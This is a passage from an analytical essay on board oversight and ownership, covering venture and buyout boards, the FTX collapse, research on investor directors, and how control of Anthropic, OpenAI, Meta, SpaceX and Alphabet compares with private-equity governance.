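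This becomes a problem when other people share the risk. Suppose the fast plan also has a one-in-twenty chance of costing customers $1 billion. That is an average loss of $50 million per start-up, more than the extra $20 million the fund expects to make. But shareholders are not normally liable for a company's debts, so the fund can lose no more than its $10 million and still prefers the fast plan. The partners' carried interest strengthens this preference, because they share in the fund's profits but bear little of its losses.

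In "Risk-Seeking Governance" (2023), the law professors Brian Broughman and Matthew Wansley argue that venture capitalists use their influence to persuade cautious founders to take more risk. In return, investors offer founders the chance to sell some shares early, job security when the company struggles, and a soft landing if it fails. If so, an engaged investor might make a company more dangerous, and might leave the founder in charge as part of the deal.

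Founders' growing control of boards fits this theory, but it also fits Ewens and Malenko's simpler explanation that plentiful money gave founders more bargaining power. Investors also do not always favour risk, since their preferred shares can make them keener than the founder to accept a modest but safe offer for the company.

### FTX

Venture investors failed to oversee the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. They valued it at $32 billion in January 2022, and it filed for bankruptcy that November. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had diverted customers' deposits to his own trading firm, Alameda Research. A jury convicted him of fraud in 2023. The judge who sentenced him put the losses at $8 billion for customers, $1.7 billion for FTX's shareholders and $1.3 billion for Alameda's lenders.

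FTX's shareholders included experienced investors such as the venture firm Sequoia Capital and Temasek, Singapore's state investment company, but no venture firm had a seat on the board. John Ray, who took over as chief executive and had earlier overseen Enron's liquidation, told the bankruptcy court that he had never seen "such a complete failure of corporate controls". Many companies in the group had never held a board meeting.

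Temasek, which wrote off $275 million on FTX, said afterwards that it had investigated the company for about eight months before investing and that the audited accounts showed a profit. Its due diligence evidently did not make up for the lack of oversight after it invested.

Sequoia's investment in FTX shows how little one failure may matter to a large fund. In the week FTX collapsed, Sequoia told its investors that one of its funds had lost $150 million on the company and had gains of about $7.5 billion elsewhere (the loss was about 2% of those gains). By the judge's figures, shareholders bore about 15% of the total loss and customers more than 70%, although the bankruptcy managers later recovered enough to repay most customers what their accounts were worth on the day of the filing.

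An investor on the board might have noticed that there were no board meetings and asked where the customers' money was. But Bankman-Fried was willing to lie, and he could have deceived a director who relied on his figures, as he deceived Temasek. Even a director who found the truth could not have dismissed him, because he controlled the company. The director could still have resigned, warned the other investors or gone to the authorities, but only if an investor had asked for a board seat.

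## Whether the effects need concentrated ownership

If the ownership view is right, most directors without a large owner behind them are as weak as an outside director at FTX would have been, whereas if the board view is right, boards with time, information and good habits achieve a lot even when ownership is scattered.

To decide between the two views, researchers would need to compare engaged and ordinary boards under both concentrated and scattered ownership. A buyout changes the board and the ownership at the same time. Suppose a company is worth £100 million while listed and £112 million after a buyout, ignoring debt and tax. The invented figures below (in millions of pounds) show three ways the £12 million gain could have arisen.

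| Board and owners | Where to find it | If the board does most of the work | If ownership does most of the work | If each needs the other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary board, scattered owners | Most listed companies | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Engaged board, scattered owners | Some listed companies with investor or activist directors | 110 | 102 | 102 |
| Ordinary board, concentrated owners | Some private companies with large holders but no fund | 102 | 110 | 102 |
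| Engaged board, concentrated owners | Buyouts | 112 | 112 | 112 |

Comparing only ordinary listed companies with buyouts cannot distinguish the three explanations. For a listed company that wants to copy a sponsor's board, the important case is an engaged board with dispersed owners. Copying the board might capture most of the gain or hardly any of it.

Start-ups provide little evidence on whether the effects need concentrated ownership because, as Ewens and Malenko point out, their venture investors are large and active shareholders. Ordinary boards under concentrated owners are also hard to find and study. An owner with a lot at stake and the votes to choose the directors can appoint an engaged board, so owners who don't are probably unusual in other ways.

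### The same directors in two settings

The 20 British interviewees of Acharya and colleagues were almost evenly split over whether ownership structure is critical, important or only somewhat helpful to a board's effectiveness. Their answers did not cover company performance.

The interviewees agreed more about particular tasks. They felt strongly that a company in need of a fundamental turnaround is better off in private hands, where the owner cares about its value in three to five years rather than the next quarter's earnings. They also gave private-equity boards 4.3 out of 5 for dealing with investors and other interested parties, compared with 3.3 for listed boards, and attributed the gap mainly to ownership. A sponsor has its own people on the board, while a listed company's chair has to deal with pension funds, small savers and hedge funds that want different things.

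This extra work with shareholders is too small to explain why listed-company directors are less involved. It takes about 10% of a listed board's time, or roughly a day and a half a year for each non-executive, while the gap in total time was 35 days.

The interviewees had all sat on both private-equity and listed boards, often at the same time, and they rated their listed boards much lower. They did not think that private-equity boards generally had abler non-executives. They were also chairs or chief executives, who have some influence over how a board works. If an engaged board were mainly a matter of habit, they could have taken the habits with them to their listed companies.

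Something about listed companies seems to have held their boards back, but it was not necessarily dispersed ownership. FTSE 100 boards were also about 50% larger than private-equity boards, and a governance code set out much of what they had to do. A chair can shrink a board or shorten its agenda without changing who owns the company.

The interviews also suggest that extra hours from one director are not enough. Chairs of listed companies spent more days on the role than chairs of private-equity companies, but the interviewees thought the listed companies' boards were less effective. The other directors may have known too little to use what the chair had learned.

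### Investor directors on listed boards

Venture capitalists and private-equity professionals sometimes join the boards of large listed companies in which they own few shares or none. They bring their experience as investors but don't have control, so their boards come fairly close to the case of an engaged board with scattered owners.

*Venture Capitalists in Mature Public Firms* (Celikyurt, 2009) examined the careers of 16,911 directors at 1,839 American listed companies between 1998 and 2006, excluding financial companies and utilities. In an average year, about 30% of the companies had at least one working venture capitalist on the board, even though those companies had been listed for almost 20 years on average. Venture capitalists held about 16% of the seats on these boards. They owned a smaller percentage of the shares than other directors did, but served on more committees.

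Some venture capitalists joined the boards of listed companies through acquisitions. In 2002 the communications equipment maker Andrew Corporation bought Celiant, which the investment firm Pequot Capital had funded. Pequot became a shareholder in Andrew, and one of its managing directors joined Andrew's board. In other cases the listed company wanted the venture capitalist's experience with young companies, and the venture firm bought no shares.

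Companies with venture capitalists on the board spent more on research and obtained more patents, and research spending rose with the number of venture capitalists. This alone is weak evidence that the directors made a difference, because a company that buys start-ups is already looking for new technology and would probably spend more on research whoever its directors were.

*Venture Capitalists on Boards of Mature Public Firms* (Celikyurt, Sevilir and Shivdasani, 2014) examines what happened after public companies appointed venture capitalists as directors. Research spending and innovation increased, operating performance improved, and share prices rose when companies announced the appointments. Comparing a company with its own past removes the effect of lasting differences between companies, but a board may appoint a venture capitalist because it has just decided to spend more on research.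 The appointment would then be as much a result of the change in strategy as a cause of it.

Private-equity professionals on boards seem to be associated with the opposite strategy. Outlook Business' *Private supervision*, a short summary of another paper by Celikyurt, reports that at least a third of the big listed companies in the sample had one on the board. Their presence was associated with lower subsequent spending on research and equipment and more caution about acquisitions. Venture capitalists and buyout specialists may each bring the habits of their trade. Companies planning to expand may also be more likely to choose venture capitalists, and those planning to economise to choose buyout specialists.

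Litov, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Venture Capitalist Directors and Managerial Incentives*, come closer to separating the director's effect from the company's plans. They used data from 1998 to 2018 on 1,707 listed American companies that had no venture backing when they listed. Where a venture capitalist sat on the committee that sets executives' pay, the chief executive's wealth depended more on the share price. It also gained more from swings in the price, as share options do, because their holder profits from a rise and need not exercise them after a fall.

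Venture capitalists on committees other than the pay committee had no such effect on pay. The result held after the researchers controlled for whether a venture fund owned part of the company. They did not find the effect among directors who joined a venture firm only after joining the company's board. This suggests that the directors' experience mattered, rather than a fund's stake or a general taste for risk at the companies that appointed them. However, companies decide who sits on each committee, and one that wanted to pay more in options might put its venture capitalist on the pay committee for that reason.

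The researchers try to address this with instrumental variables, including whether a company's home city has direct flights to San Francisco or Boston, where many venture capitalists work. This is less convincing than the airline study of start-ups, which compared the same company before and after a new route opened. A city with direct flights to San Francisco probably has more technology companies competing for executives, which could raise option pay regardless of who was on the board.

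Even if the effect is real, shareholders may not always welcome it. Total pay was higher where venture capitalists sat on the pay committee, and the targets in chief executives' contracts put more weight on growth and less on profit and the share price. A director used to start-ups may be encouraging a company to take start-up levels of risk that it does not need.

Venture capitalists on nominating and governance committees also made it more likely that a chief executive would be forced out after poor share returns. By contrast, the sponsor directors whom Cornelli and Karakaş studied seemed to rely less on recent results when deciding whether to replace a chief executive. If both findings are right, an investor on a listed board acts more like a strict independent director than like a sponsor's partner, which would make sense if the investor has only one vote in nine and no analysts.

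Directors with no investing background can affect a listed company's value too. *External Networking and Internal Firm Governance* (Fracassi and Tate, 2012) studied S&P 1500 companies, using directors' deaths and retirements, which change a board without changing the company's owners. Ties between directors and the chief executive reduced the company's value, especially where other checks on management were missing. Companies whose boards had more of these ties also made more acquisitions that destroyed value. So the people on a board can matter a good deal even when the owners stay the same, which is hard to reconcile with a strict view that the effects need concentrated ownership, although avoiding a compliant board is easier than building an engaged one.

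Investors also seem to value directors who understand the business. *Is Director Industry Experience Valuable?* covers 688 outside directors who joined S&P 500 boards between 2005 and 2010. The share-price return on the announcement was about 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points higher when the new director had experience in the company's industry. At a company worth $20 billion, half a percentage point is $100 million, about 300 times an average director's annual pay. The return reflects what investors expected that day, not what the director went on to do.

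### Small stakes and borrowed votes

Activist funds fall between scattered and concentrated ownership. They own much more than an ordinary director and much less than a sponsor, and they need other shareholders' votes to win a seat. Gilson and Gordon write that an activist's credibility depends on a substantial investment in the company and a visible record of earlier campaigns. The stake therefore gives the fund a reason to work and also shows the other shareholders that the fund will lose money if its advice is bad.

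Activists' directors also have support that other listed-company directors lack. Acharya and colleagues observe that many activists who join a listed board insist on a budget for staff. Les Brun of Merck thought that independent directors could demand more resources too, and that it was up to each of them to do so. If he is right, ordinary directors lack analysts partly because they don't ask for them.

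Trian succeeded at BNY Mellon with few votes but more than $1 billion at stake. Its success is better evidence that an engaged director can be effective without control than that one can be effective without a large investment.

Pension funds and asset managers often hold bigger stakes than activists do, but have mostly done less with them. In the early 1990s, some reformers hoped these institutions would become "relational investors", committed long-term partners in building a company. Gilson and Gordon explain that most institutions instead spread their money over a great many companies and keep fees as low as they can.

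A large shareholding gives investors a reason to monitor a company only if the people who do the monitoring keep a reasonable part of the gain, as a sponsor's partners do through carried interest. Suppose an index fund owns 5% of a $20 billion company, a stake worth $1 billion. If better oversight raised the company's value by 1%, the fund's investors would gain $10 million, but a manager who charges 0.05% a year would earn only an extra $5,000 a year.

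The conglomerate Tyco International is a rare example of a listed company whose board worked much like a sponsor's. Sandra Wijnberg joined the board in 2003, after an accounting scandal. According to her account at the 2021 conference on Board 3.0, published in the Journal of Applied Corporate Finance, the company brought in a whole new board, which worked with the executives to replace about 200 of the top 300 managers. They twice split the company into three, and Wijnberg believed the changes created a huge amount of value for shareholders.

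This is one director's account of a board she was proud of, and Tyco's situation was unusual. The scandal had made drastic change easier to accept and meant that the new directors started together, as directors do after a buyout. A healthy listed company would struggle to arrange such a fresh start.

### Large owners without a fund

Private companies without a buyout fund can show the effect of concentrated ownership alone. Gao and colleagues compared 5,342 listed American companies with 2,300 large private ones between 2001 and 2011, excluding companies that were in the process of listing or delisting. The five largest outside shareholders held 49% of the average private company and 18% of the average listed one.

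These companies are unusual for private companies. About 90% of the data come from annual reports to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which unlisted companies must file mainly when they have at least 500 shareholders. Many of the companies therefore had a few large shareholders alongside hundreds of small ones.

Private companies changed their chief executives in 7.9% of company-years, and listed companies in 9.6%. Allowing for size, results, industry and other differences widened the gap to about 3 percentage points. Private companies also reacted less to bad results. When return on assets fell from the median to the 25th percentile, the chance of a change rose by about 1.5 points at a listed company and 0.9 points at a private one.

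Across the whole sample, falling profits had less effect on chief executives' jobs where there were large outside shareholders, and more effect where the board was more independent. But the gap between listed and private companies remained when the researchers allowed for these differences.

The patience of British sponsors after a buyout now looks less unusual. The yearly rate of change at their companies was 5.2 points lower than at the paired listed companies. If about 3 points of that is normal for any private company, more than half of the difference may be unrelated to the sponsor's directors. This is only a rough guide, because the two studies cover different countries and years.

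Slower replacement of chief executives could mean that large owners understand the business and ignore a bad year, or that they are too comfortable with the managers they know. Gao and colleagues tried to tell these explanations apart by comparing what happened at each company after it changed its chief executive with what happened at a similar company that had kept its own.

| Difference from similar companies, one year after a change | Private companies | Listed companies |
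|---|---|---|
| Return on assets, average | +3.5 points | +2.3 points |
| Return on assets, median | +1.7 points | +0.6 points |
| Sales growth, average | +16.0 points | +9.2 points |

The researchers conclude that private companies are not too slow to replace chief executives, and that pressure from short-term shareholders may make listed companies too quick to do so. Their comparison among listed companies supports this, since those with the most short-term shareholders changed chief executives more often than those with the fewest and improved less afterwards.

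The larger improvement at private companies may also arise because their owners remove only the very worst chief executives. Each removal should then bring a large gain, even if removing a few more would have been worthwhile. The researchers matched companies on their earlier profits and sales, but accounts do not capture everything that owners know about a manager.

Concentrated ownership alone did not bring higher profits in this sample. The median return on assets was 4.1% a year at private companies and 5.2% at listed ones, though the comparison is biased against companies that stay private because successful ones are more likely to list. Like buyouts, the private companies carried more debt, about twice as much as listed ones relative to their size, but they did not show the gains that buyout sponsors claim.

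Pay also differed from that in buyouts. The median chief executive owned 1.5% of a private company and 0.5% of a listed one, compared with 5.4% in Kaplan and Strömberg's buyouts. Gao and colleagues cite research suggesting that private companies rely on monitoring the chief executive directly and make less use of formal performance targets, whereas sponsors use both.

Buyout funds therefore seem more likely than large owners in general to give managers a big stake. A fund has to sell within a few years and needs managers who want to sell when it does. A family that means to keep its company has less need for this arrangement.

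These results do not show how engaged the private companies' boards were. Some of the large shareholders may have worked as hard as a sponsor, and others may have done nothing. The results are evidence that having large owners does not reproduce the effects of a buyout, but they do not show whether the difference comes from the board, the fund's incentives or the plan to sell.

### Finding a substitute for the large owner

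A controlling owner gives a board a motive to monitor management, the power to act and access to information. A company with scattered owners would have to get each of these through contracts, its charter or the law, and some are much easier to get than others.

A contract can give directors a financial motive through shares or options. In private-equity companies, the independent non-executives usually hold a meaningful amount of equity alongside the sponsor and the managers. British listed companies had little room to copy this when Acharya and colleagues did their interviews, because the governance code discouraged options and performance pay for non-executives. The code was meant to keep them independent of management, but it also removed some of their financial motive.

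Directors may also care about their standing. Hasan, Khurshed and colleagues (2018), in *Do venture capital firms benefit from a presence on boards of directors*, found that venture firms raised more money after their officers joined S&P 1500 boards, and were more likely to sell their own investments successfully. This helps explain why a busy venture capitalist would join the board of a company in which the firm has no stake. But the firm seems to benefit from the seat and its contacts, not necessarily from the director doing the job well.

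Directors' concern for their reputations can also make governance worse. *The Labor Market for Directors and Externalities in Corporate Governance* (Levit and Malenko, 2014) models directors who hope for invitations to other boards. Being tough brings a director more invitations if most companies want directors who stand up for shareholders, but fewer if most boards answer to their managers. Concern for reputation therefore makes strong systems of governance stronger and weak ones weaker. Directors worried about their reputations may also become too aggressive, a complaint that some chief executives make in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Biased Boards* (2024).

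Evidence from listed companies indicates that directors with small stakes influence pay, research and dismissals. It does not cover whether better pay would get an ordinary director to work the way a sponsor's partner does.

The law has the best record as a substitute for the power that comes with concentrated ownership. Reforms in Eastern Europe and Central Asia that let boards dismiss chief executives gave funds much of the control that a majority of the votes would have given them, although the funds still held large stakes.

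American and British boards already have the legal power to dismiss a chief executive, so the obstacle at a listed company is usually the other directors. An investor with one seat on a board of nine needs four of them to agree. A private-equity sponsor's directors may also have to persuade their colleagues, but everyone on the board knows that the sponsor can replace directors who disagree.

Start-ups routinely use charters to protect investors' board seats. But in the five countries where boards could get the power of dismissal only through a charter amendment, no company in the sample made one. Perhaps the shareholders who would have had to vote for the amendment already had control and saw no reason to share it. A charter works best as a substitute for concentrated ownership when investors can insist on its terms before they invest.

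A charter can also give someone power without a matching stake. Gilson and Gordon describe technology companies that listed with two classes of shares so that their founders could keep pursuing a personal vision. The founder can then outvote everyone else while owning a minority of the company, and so has the power of a concentrated owner but only part of the motive.

Directors can get much of their information without control. Before the reforms, the funds in Eastern Europe got it through board seats and regular contact with the company. Listed companies also buy information for their directors when they consider a merger.

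Part of the remedy is easy to apply. Wijnberg, who chaired the audit committees of two listed companies, argued that the essence of good governance is for the board to set its own agenda instead of leaving it to management. A chair could do that at the next meeting. Finding time is harder because routine or planned items filled most of the meetings in the FTSE 100 case studies.

Staffing is a harder problem because the analysts in Board 3.0's internal office would depend for their careers on the company whose managers they were examining, whereas a sponsor's analysts work for the sponsor. In Gilson and Gordon's more ambitious variant, a private-equity firm would buy a stake and bring its own analysts, which would solve the problem only by bringing back a large investor.

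## How the ownership of frontier AI developers compares

Alphabet, Meta, SpaceX, OpenAI and Anthropic train many of the most capable AI models, and at each of them one person or a small group chooses most of the board. At Meta and SpaceX, the chief executive holds most of the votes. At Alphabet, Google's parent company, two founders who no longer run the business hold most of them. At OpenAI and Anthropic, bodies set up to protect a public mission choose most or all of the board. None of the five is controlled by an outside investor that owns nearly all the equity, as in a buyout. The figures below are recent and change with every funding round and share sale.

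### Where founders hold the votes

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, has about 60% of its votes, according to *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power For Founders Ahead of IPO*, a Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle. His shares carry ten votes each, so he can outvote all other shareholders combined with far less than half of the equity. Meta's directors could vote to dismiss him, but he has the votes to replace them.

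SpaceX became an AI developer by buying xAI, Elon Musk's AI company (Axios, *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out*, 2026). It went public in June 2026 with Musk as both chief executive and chairman. According to the filing, Musk held 12.3% of the Class A shares, which have one vote each, and 93.6% of the Class B shares, which have ten, giving him 85.1% of the votes (investingLive, 2026). These percentages imply that he owned about half of the equity before the sale, although his stake was 42% according to a letter from investors described by Fortune (2026). On either figure, Musk's stake is the closest of any here to a buyout fund's, but he is also the manager a fund would oversee.

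Under SpaceX's amended draft prospectus (*S-1/A#1*), Musk elects a majority of the board through his Class B shares and the rest through his majority of all the votes. CII (2026), an association of American institutional investors, objected that Class B holders could elect and remove 51% of the directors for as long as a single Class B share existed. Only a Class B vote can remove Musk as chief executive, chairman or director, so, according to Fortune's account of the investors' letter, he cannot be removed unless he votes for it.

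SpaceX's board nevertheless looks more like a venture-backed company's than any other board here. It has nine members, according to RTÉ's *Musk and insiders to retain voting control of SpaceX after IPO*. Five are venture or private-equity investors and a sixth is a Google executive, according to the list in IBTimes UK's *Musk to Seize Total Control of SpaceX IPO*. Such directors may know the company well and have a lot of money in it, but they serve with Musk's consent and could not remove him.

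Alphabet comes closest to having an outside owner. Its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, have long held just over half of the votes with a little over a tenth of the equity, while the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, is a hired manager without that voting power. Together, Page and Brin could replace the board and, through it, the chief executive. Because Alphabet is worth trillions of dollars, even their small share of the equity gives them a lot to gain from good oversight. But they are founders who both sit on the board, and Brin has gone back to working on Google's AI models, so he is partly overseeing his own work.

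### Anthropic and its Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic went public in November 2026. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people affected by its conduct. When it set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust, Anthropic explained that this legal form allows directors to consider the public but does not make them answerable to it. The Trust is meant to supply that accountability.

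The Trust holds one special share with no claim on profits. It has the general right to elect and remove a majority of the directors, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the version of its prospectus filed three days before the sale closed. Zinner (2026) reports in *Anthropic After the IPO* that this majority is four of the seven directors, though one of the four seats needs an additional approval. The Trust has places for five trustees, who choose their successors and serve one-year terms that they can renew without limit.

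*Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg 2026) lists the four trustees in office in late October: Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national-security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. The prospectus describes trustees as financially disinterested people with expertise in fields that include AI safety. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (Mowshowitz 2026, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*) thinks the present group looks like a good-governance body rather than an AI safety one.

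The seven co-founders control the other three seats. A company they own together holds another special share, which carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters however many new shares Anthropic issues. Each founder also has about 240 million ordinary shares and has pledged to give away 80% of them. The seven holdings together make up roughly 10% of the company. If a majority of the founders cannot agree on how to use the special share, its votes follow those of the ordinary shareholders. The special share lapses once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

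The largest outside holders have no such power. Amazon owns 14.6% of Anthropic and Google 13.4%, according to Zinner, but their shares carry no votes on general matters, so almost none of their influence comes from voting. Google, which makes competing models, had also agreed by contract to hold no more than 15%, Fortune reported in June. If Anthropic is worth about $1.5 trillion, a 1% increase in its value would be worth $2.2 billion to Amazon. Amazon's share of the gain from oversight would therefore easily exceed the cost (*s × G > c*), but it has no votes on general matters with which to act on what it learns.

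*Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous loops (2026), reports that before the listing, common shareholders elected two directors, the Trust elected four, and investors holding preferred shares elected one, Yasmin Razavi. The three seats outside the Trust's control are now filled by a general vote, and the founders' share is large enough to decide it.

The Trust's board majority has been weaker in practice than in the charter. One of its directors resigned in May 2026, and loops found the seat still empty in early October. That left three directors chosen by the Trust and three by others, with the chief executive, Dario Amodei, able to break a tie. According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), the Trust also has no authority over strategy or daily management. It must work mainly through the directors it picks, so its trustees are one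 step further from the business than a sponsor's partners, who sit on the board themselves.

Commentators disagree about who could overrule the Trust. In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (May 2026), the Harvard legal scholars Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter treated a large enough majority of investors as able to end it. In October, loops found no such mechanism in the charter and inferred that it must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published. Mowshowitz, who read the later prospectus, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. If Mowshowitz is right, the people being overseen now largely hold the power to remove their overseers, as if the managers of a buyout could vote to end the fund's control.

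### OpenAI and its Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation is the nonprofit from which OpenAI grew. According to Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, the Foundation appoints every director of the for-profit company, so investors elect none, and its Safety and Security Committee can veto decisions that affect safety.

The Foundation does have a financial stake. OpenAI used to cap investors' returns, but in May 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that it was moving to "a normal capital structure where everyone has stock", according to The Flaw's *Fiduciary Duties, Public Benefit, and Profits*. When the change took effect that October, OpenAI said the Foundation held about 26% and Microsoft about 27%, with employees and other investors holding the rest. Later funding rounds will have reduced both percentages. OpenAI announced in June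 2026 that it had filed confidentially to go public, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, and its public prospectus should give exact figures.

The Foundation owns a quarter of the equity but can choose the whole board, as a buyout fund can. A buyout fund's partners, however, are outside the company and need the fund's investors to back their next fund. Nearly all of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so the power to dismiss the company's directors is held mostly by those same directors. The main outside check comes from state attorneys general, who agreed to the terms of the 2025 restructuring and require the Foundation to focus on safety.

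### Set beside a buyout and a late-stage start-up

| Company | Largest holders of equity | Who elects and removes directors | Investors on the board | Controlling body without equity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical buyout | One fund, with 80% or more | The fund | Several of the sponsor's staff | None |
| Late-stage start-up | Founders and several venture funds | Founders and investors each choose some | About three, by right | None |
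| Alphabet | Institutions; founders have a little over 10% | Page and Brin, with just over half the votes | None by right | None |
| Meta | Institutions and Zuckerberg | Zuckerberg, with about 60% of the votes | None by right | None |
| SpaceX | Musk, with 42% to 50% before listing | Musk, with 85.1% of the votes | Five investors and a Google executive | None |
| OpenAI | Microsoft about 27%, Foundation about 26% (October 2025) | The Foundation | None by right | None, since the Foundation owns shares |
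| Anthropic | Amazon 14.6%, Google 13.4%, founders about 10% | The Trust elects four of seven, the founders' share three | None by right | The Trust; the founders' special share also carries no equity |

None of the five resembles an ordinary late-stage start-up either. Venture investors control most start-ups' boards by the fourth financing round, but Anthropic's investors chose one director in seven while it was private, even though it had raised $141 billion by Mowshowitz's count. That fits Ewens and Malenko's finding that founders keep control when money is plentiful.

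At Anthropic, at least, computing contracts play a role roughly like that of heavy debt. The company's contracts, nearly all for computing capacity, commit it to about $900 billion of spending over many years, Zinner reports, and $70.7 billion of that is due in the twelve months after September 2026. Its revenue in the third quarter was $16.8 billion, or about $67 billion at a yearly rate. These payments press managers to bring in money, as interest payments do after a buyout. The pressure is weaker for now, because the company expects to keep about $117 billion from its share sale. Jensen valued debt for curbing waste, but a growing AI developer that has to cover its computing bills may instead release products sooner.

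The suppliers also have contract rights over when Anthropic can draw some of its financing and what happens if it misses rent. Several also own shares. A supplier could use such rights to press for changes, though Zinner notes that having the rights is not evidence that any supplier has used them this way.

### Why OpenAI's board could not make a dismissal last

In November 2023, OpenAI's board used the strongest power an engaged board has when four of its six members dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. The board, which belonged to a nonprofit that controlled OpenAI's for-profit business, said publicly that he had not been consistently candid with it. Safety concerns reportedly played a part too. Nearly all of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman was back within five days. The directors who had put safety first then lost their seats.

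These directors had more first-hand experience of the chief executive than most boards of listed companies do, but they lacked important information. One of them, Helen Toner, later said that the board learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. In 2026, former directors testified in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that Altman had misled them. A director who believes that a chief executive is withholding information has good reason to dismiss him, but lacks many of the details that would persuade others.

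The board legally needed nobody's permission to remove the chief executive, but it then had to persuade the staff rather than shareholders. A series of frustrating conversations was as hard to convey to 770 employees as it had been to shareholders' meetings in Eastern Europe. The board also had no successor ready and appointed two interim chief executives in three days.

The independent directors who removed OpenAI's chief executive held no equity, while those opposing them had money at stake. Microsoft had invested billions of dollars without getting a board seat, and could offer jobs to everyone who left. Employees owned interests in the business, and a planned share sale would soon let them sell some of those for cash. In a buyout, the same fund holds the votes and most of the money, so an ousted chief executive has no larger investor to turn to. Managers usually cannot sell their shares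 until the fund sells, which makes a mass walkout expensive for them.

Some of this has changed. The Foundation now owns ordinary shares, so a collapse in the company's value would cost it money for its charitable work. The board is also friendlier to Altman, who, by Gioino's account, selected its members. Fried told Gioino that the directors are no more constrained than they were in 2023, and that the next generation of them may be less agreeable. Fried is right about the law, since investors still cannot remove the directors. But the directors, staff and investors all now know that the staff and investors prevailed the last time the board dismissed the chief executive.

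### Time and information

The findings about time and information seem the easiest to apply to AI developers, because they require the least from an owner. In October 2026, Anthropic's safety and risk committee consisted of Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report carried by KSL. Someone who runs a large drug company is unlikely to have the 54 days a year that British private-equity directors reportedly gave. Anthropic's Trust could look for directors with more time without changing anyone's shareholding.

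Information may matter more than hours. A mission body could employ its own analysts, as a sponsor does, so that they would not answer to the managers whose work they check. Anthropic's charter already goes some way towards this by entitling the Trust to advance notice of certain actions, including the transfer of a sufficiently capable model to someone else. Notice is useful only if someone at the Trust has the time and knowledge to interpret it.

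At Meta and SpaceX, better-informed directors would still have to persuade a controlling chief executive. Their knowledge could help, since a founder may listen to a director he trusts, and venture directors in start-ups seem to help mostly through advice. But whether bad news led to a change would depend on how the founder responded to it.

### Dismissal

Buyout sponsors make many of their chief executive changes around the time they buy a company. Nobody is going to buy control of the frontier AI developers, so the relevant evidence is on founders and on boards that dismiss a chief executive when the company is not changing hands.

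The study of law changes in Eastern Europe and Central Asia suggests that the power to dismiss a chief executive is valuable even without a majority of the shares. On that evidence, the arrangements at Anthropic and OpenAI are better than those at Meta and SpaceX, because the directors can act without the chief executive's consent. The 2023 episode at OpenAI shows the limit of this reasoning, because staff at most companies in the study had few other offers and could not all leave for a richer rival.

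The research on founders is also mixed: replacing one can help a start-up succeed, but it can also drive staff away. At an AI developer, a few hundred researchers hold much of the knowledge, and competitors would hire them within a week. For its power to dismiss a founder to be credible, a board would need to line up a successor whom the staff respect and agree terms with its largest investors before it acts. Private-equity sponsors often line up a successor, but they never need to agree terms with other investors.

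### Operational help

Sponsors' operational help is the benefit that applies least to frontier AI developers. The gains from it were clearest in companies that were short of money, badly managed or too small to have good systems. Anthropic has more than $100 billion from its listing, and none of the other four developers is struggling to find customers. Large investors in AI developers do supply chips and data centres that the companies need, but by contract rather than through the board.

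Frontier AI developers may benefit from the closer tracking of daily operations that executives described to Cohn and colleagues. A board could review incidents, failed tests and overdue security fixes every month, the way a sponsor reviews cash. Its priorities would still determine whether it paid for the fixes.

### Would an owner protect the public?

An owner who cares only about money pays for a precaution if it would save the company more than it costs. Large AI developers have a lot to lose, which is the best argument for trusting their owners. After a serious failure, customers can leave, regulators can fine the company or shut down a product, and a $1.5 trillion company can pay damages that would bankrupt a start-up. For ordinary failures, such as a coding tool that leaks clients' data, a diligent owner's interests are fairly close to the public's.

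The interests of shareholders and society diverge when the possible harm is larger than the company's value. Suppose a precaution costs $3 billion and removes a one-in-a-thousand chance of an accident that would cost the world $10 trillion. On average, it prevents $10 billion of harm, so society should want it. But shareholders cannot lose more than the $1.5 trillion that the company is worth, so their average loss is at most $1.5 billion, half the price of the precaution. An attentive board acting for them would turn it down, and a more attentive board would do so more reliably.

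Competition makes precautions even more costly, because a developer that delays a model may lose customers to one that does not. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus to mean that AI that speeds up AI research is the core of the company's plan, and that the company would lose to its rivals without it. He also concludes that Anthropic will not slow down on its own. If he is right, even a developer whose board majority answers to a mission body accepts much of an investor's reasoning about competition.

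Broadly diversified shareholders have somewhat better reasons to care about a disaster at one AI developer. A pension fund that owns a slice of the whole stock market would bear part of the damage to other companies. But the founders of Meta, SpaceX and Anthropic can outvote these shareholders.

The case for a mission body starts from this gap. Weiss (2026), a legal scholar, uses the term Aligned Structuring for dividing control and economic rights among entrepreneurs, investors and other stakeholders to keep a company's decisions in line with a wider purpose. A trustee with no shares gains nothing by approving a dangerous product. But if the trustee's share *s* is zero, *s × G* is also zero, so the trustee gets no return on the effort of close oversight, however much the company improves. Buyout directors work hard because they are paid for results, whereas a mission body has to find people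 who will work as hard for a fee, for their reputation or out of conviction.

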